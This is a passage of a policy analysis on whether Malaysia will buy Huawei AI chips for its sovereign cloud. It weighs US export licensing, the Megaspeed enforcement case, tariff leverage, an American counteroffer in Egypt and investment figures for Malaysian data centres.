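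Tariffs also now take longer to impose. In 2025 Trump could threaten a new rate one day and impose it soon afterwards. Under Section 301, his officials must first investigate a practice, find it unfair and usually hear objections. They would struggle to justify a tariff aimed openly at a Malaysian computer purchase. It would be simpler to treat Malaysia less generously in a case already under way.

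### A better offer: American AI exports and the bid in Egypt

Washington can also compete by promoting American AI exports. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a programme to export AI as a complete package, from chips and servers to models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the Commerce Department chooses which to support. Federal agencies can then help with loans, guarantees, political risk insurance or feasibility studies.

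The reasoning is that Huawei can offer a government one contract for nearly everything, including installation. Nvidia sells chips and systems but does not normally build and run national clouds. A buyer in a country with few AI engineers might choose Huawei's inferior chips because they come with the rest of the system.

Egypt is an early test. In September 2026, American officials were preparing an offer there to rival Huawei's bid to supply 2,008 chips, according to Bloomberg. Few terms of the American offer are public. The hardware need not be expensive. If Huawei is offering 910Cs, nine of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 machines would match their combined rated speed, at about $27 million in 2025 prices. Financing, electricity and an American company willing to do the work may be harder to arrange than the chips.

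Malaysia needs this help less than Egypt does. It is richer, it has already budgeted the money, and Telekom Malaysia already runs Nvidia chips. The second tender Malaysia was discussing in September would be the closest equivalent to the Egyptian counterbid.

In an October 2025 letter on smuggling, Senator Tom Cotton proposed a smaller inducement, quicker customs clearance for American chips that contain technology to prevent diversion. Fast, predictable deliveries would be worth more to Malaysian operators now that they need licences. For the sovereign cloud, Washington's most useful offer would probably be a prompt export licence for Telekom Malaysia. Without one, American officials would be asking the company to choose an American product while another part of their government held up its delivery.

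### How much does Malaysia have at stake?

Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in 86 data centre and cloud computing projects in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). This was 35.2% of all approved investment. The sovereign AI project is worth about 1.6% of the data centre and cloud investment. If buying Huawei's chips for it put even a small share of the other projects at risk, the purchase would be a bad bargain in purely financial terms.

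American investment matters to Malaysia well beyond data centres. Americans accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of the investment approved in those nine months, more than investors from any other foreign country. China and Singapore followed with around 38 billion each. The American share was about 17% of all approved investment, foreign and domestic.

These are approvals, so they measure plans better than spending. The 117 data centres that ministers often mention are also approved projects, according to Reuters. Their combined maximum power demand is about 23,500 megawatts, while the industry's working capacity is about 1,400 megawatts, or 6% of that. Most of what Malaysia could lose is therefore still unbuilt, and companies can cancel or move planned data centres more easily than finished ones.

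Much of the existing business depends on both China and American chips. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites people in the industry who say that about half of the working capacity serves the Chinese market. Those customers came to Malaysia largely because Nvidia's chips were there. The remote-access rule threatens the business of serving Chinese customers with American chips.

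Banks and investors reacted before BIS published the rule. Bankers told Teoh that by 13 November banks had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia, and that they expected delays of up to six months. "The moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you," one said. Shares in YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's partners in Malaysia, lost an eighth of their value that week because investors were unsure how much business the company did with Megaspeed. The fall reduced the company's market value by 5.5 billion ringgit, nearly three times the budget of the sovereign cloud.

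The boom may already have been slowing. Data centre approvals totalled 95.8 billion ringgit in the first half of the year, or about 48 billion a quarter, then fell to about 28 billion in the third quarter. Approvals vary a lot between quarters, so the drop could be chance, but it means that later weakness cannot all be attributed to Washington.

Exposure also varies by operator. American-owned data centres are exempt from the new licence requirement for Malaysia. Some others mainly serve social media and shopping companies, and the limit on Chinese customers does not cover those companies' recommendation systems. Operators that rely on Chinese AI developers are the most exposed. One person who had managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

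A broad cut-off would also damage American business in Malaysia, where Oracle, Microsoft and Nvidia earn money. That makes pressure on particular companies much more believable than a threat to stop all shipments.

### How has Malaysia responded?

Malaysia has mostly tried to show that it can be trusted with American chips. Its first important step was the July 2025 directive on advanced AI chips leaving the country, which Teoh describes as a permit requirement. Malaysia does not require a licence to import such chips or require data centres to disclose who uses their computers. The government could therefore check a shipment at the port but might never learn that a Chinese company was renting the same chips remotely.

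In November 2026 its position on Megaspeed became noticeably tougher within two weeks:

- On 10 November, Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had made a formal request.
- On 13 November, MITI said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country.
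- On 18 November, Johari told data centre operators to comply with the new US rules. Malaysia was by then investigating Megaspeed's local unit, Reuters reported.
- On 24 November, MITI had the investment agency MIDA tell operators not to host the seven listed companies, rent space to them or provide them with services.

The last instruction seems to go further than American law required. An Entity Listing restricts what others may supply to a company, and renting it floor space in Johor may not count. BIS does advise caution in any dealings with a listed company, and MITI may have preferred to leave no doubt.

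Huawei is also on the Entity List, yet Malaysia's cybersecurity agency signed an agreement with it in July 2026. Malaysia evidently does not treat the list as binding in general. It enforced the list against Megaspeed because the case threatened its supply of Nvidia chips. If American officials made clear that buying Huawei chips threatened the same supply, Malaysia might treat them much as it treated Megaspeed.

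Malaysia has tried to emphasise its own law. Deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin told parliament on 19 November that the review of re-exported chips would take place under domestic law, but that operators wanting advanced American chips must also follow American rules (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Johari said that Malaysia had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports and could not "simply accuse".

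The government was also unsure what the new rule required. Johari asked Washington to explain the licensing process and how the rule applied to data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). In early December, Anwar told Johari and the second finance minister, Ameer Hamzah, to find out how the restrictions would affect the country's semiconductor industry, according to CNA's *Malaysia PM Anwar chooses ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). None of these statements is known to have mentioned Huawei.

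### Will dependence on Nvidia deter a Huawei purchase or encourage one?

One prediction is that Malaysia will avoid Huawei because it needs American chips too much. The figures and the government's behaviour both support this. The government withdrew a deputy minister's remarks about Huawei within a day in May 2025, and it moved quickly against Megaspeed in November 2026. Telekom Malaysia now has a particular reason to be cautious, because the American bureau that warned against the 910C also decides on the company's Nvidia licences.

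The main evidence against this prediction is that Malaysia was reportedly leaning towards Huawei in September 2026, even though its data centres already depended on Nvidia and officials knew about the American warning. They may have judged that Washington would not punish a whole industry over one government system. The licence requirement has weakened that assumption, because BIS can now pressure one company without affecting the others.

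The opposite prediction is that tighter American controls will push Malaysia towards Huawei. The US warning has just shown why a government might want one important system outside Washington's control. If BIS delayed Telekom Malaysia's licence for a year, Huawei might be the only supplier able to deliver in time.

For the industry as a whole, though, Huawei cannot replace Nvidia. Huawei's 384-chip machine draws about 559 kilowatts, so filling just a tenth of Malaysia's working capacity, or 140 megawatts, would take roughly 96,000 Ascend chips, before allowing for cooling. That is nearly half of what the head of BIS said Huawei could make in 2025, and Chinese customers already want more than the company produces. Chinese AI developers would also have little reason to rent Ascend chips in Johor when they can use them at home.

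Tighter supply could therefore encourage a small state purchase but not a general move to Huawei by private operators. Even the state might still face an American obstacle if BIS decided that deliveries of the 910C to Malaysia need a licence too.

Over the next few months, dependence on American chips will probably be the stronger influence. Data centres that serve Chinese companies must obtain their licences by 17 February, and the tariff talks will continue into the first quarter of 2027. This is an unusually bad time for Malaysia to announce a contract with Huawei, so a public commitment to the 910C before April looks unlikely. BIS could change that by refusing Telekom Malaysia the Nvidia chips that American officials want it to buy.
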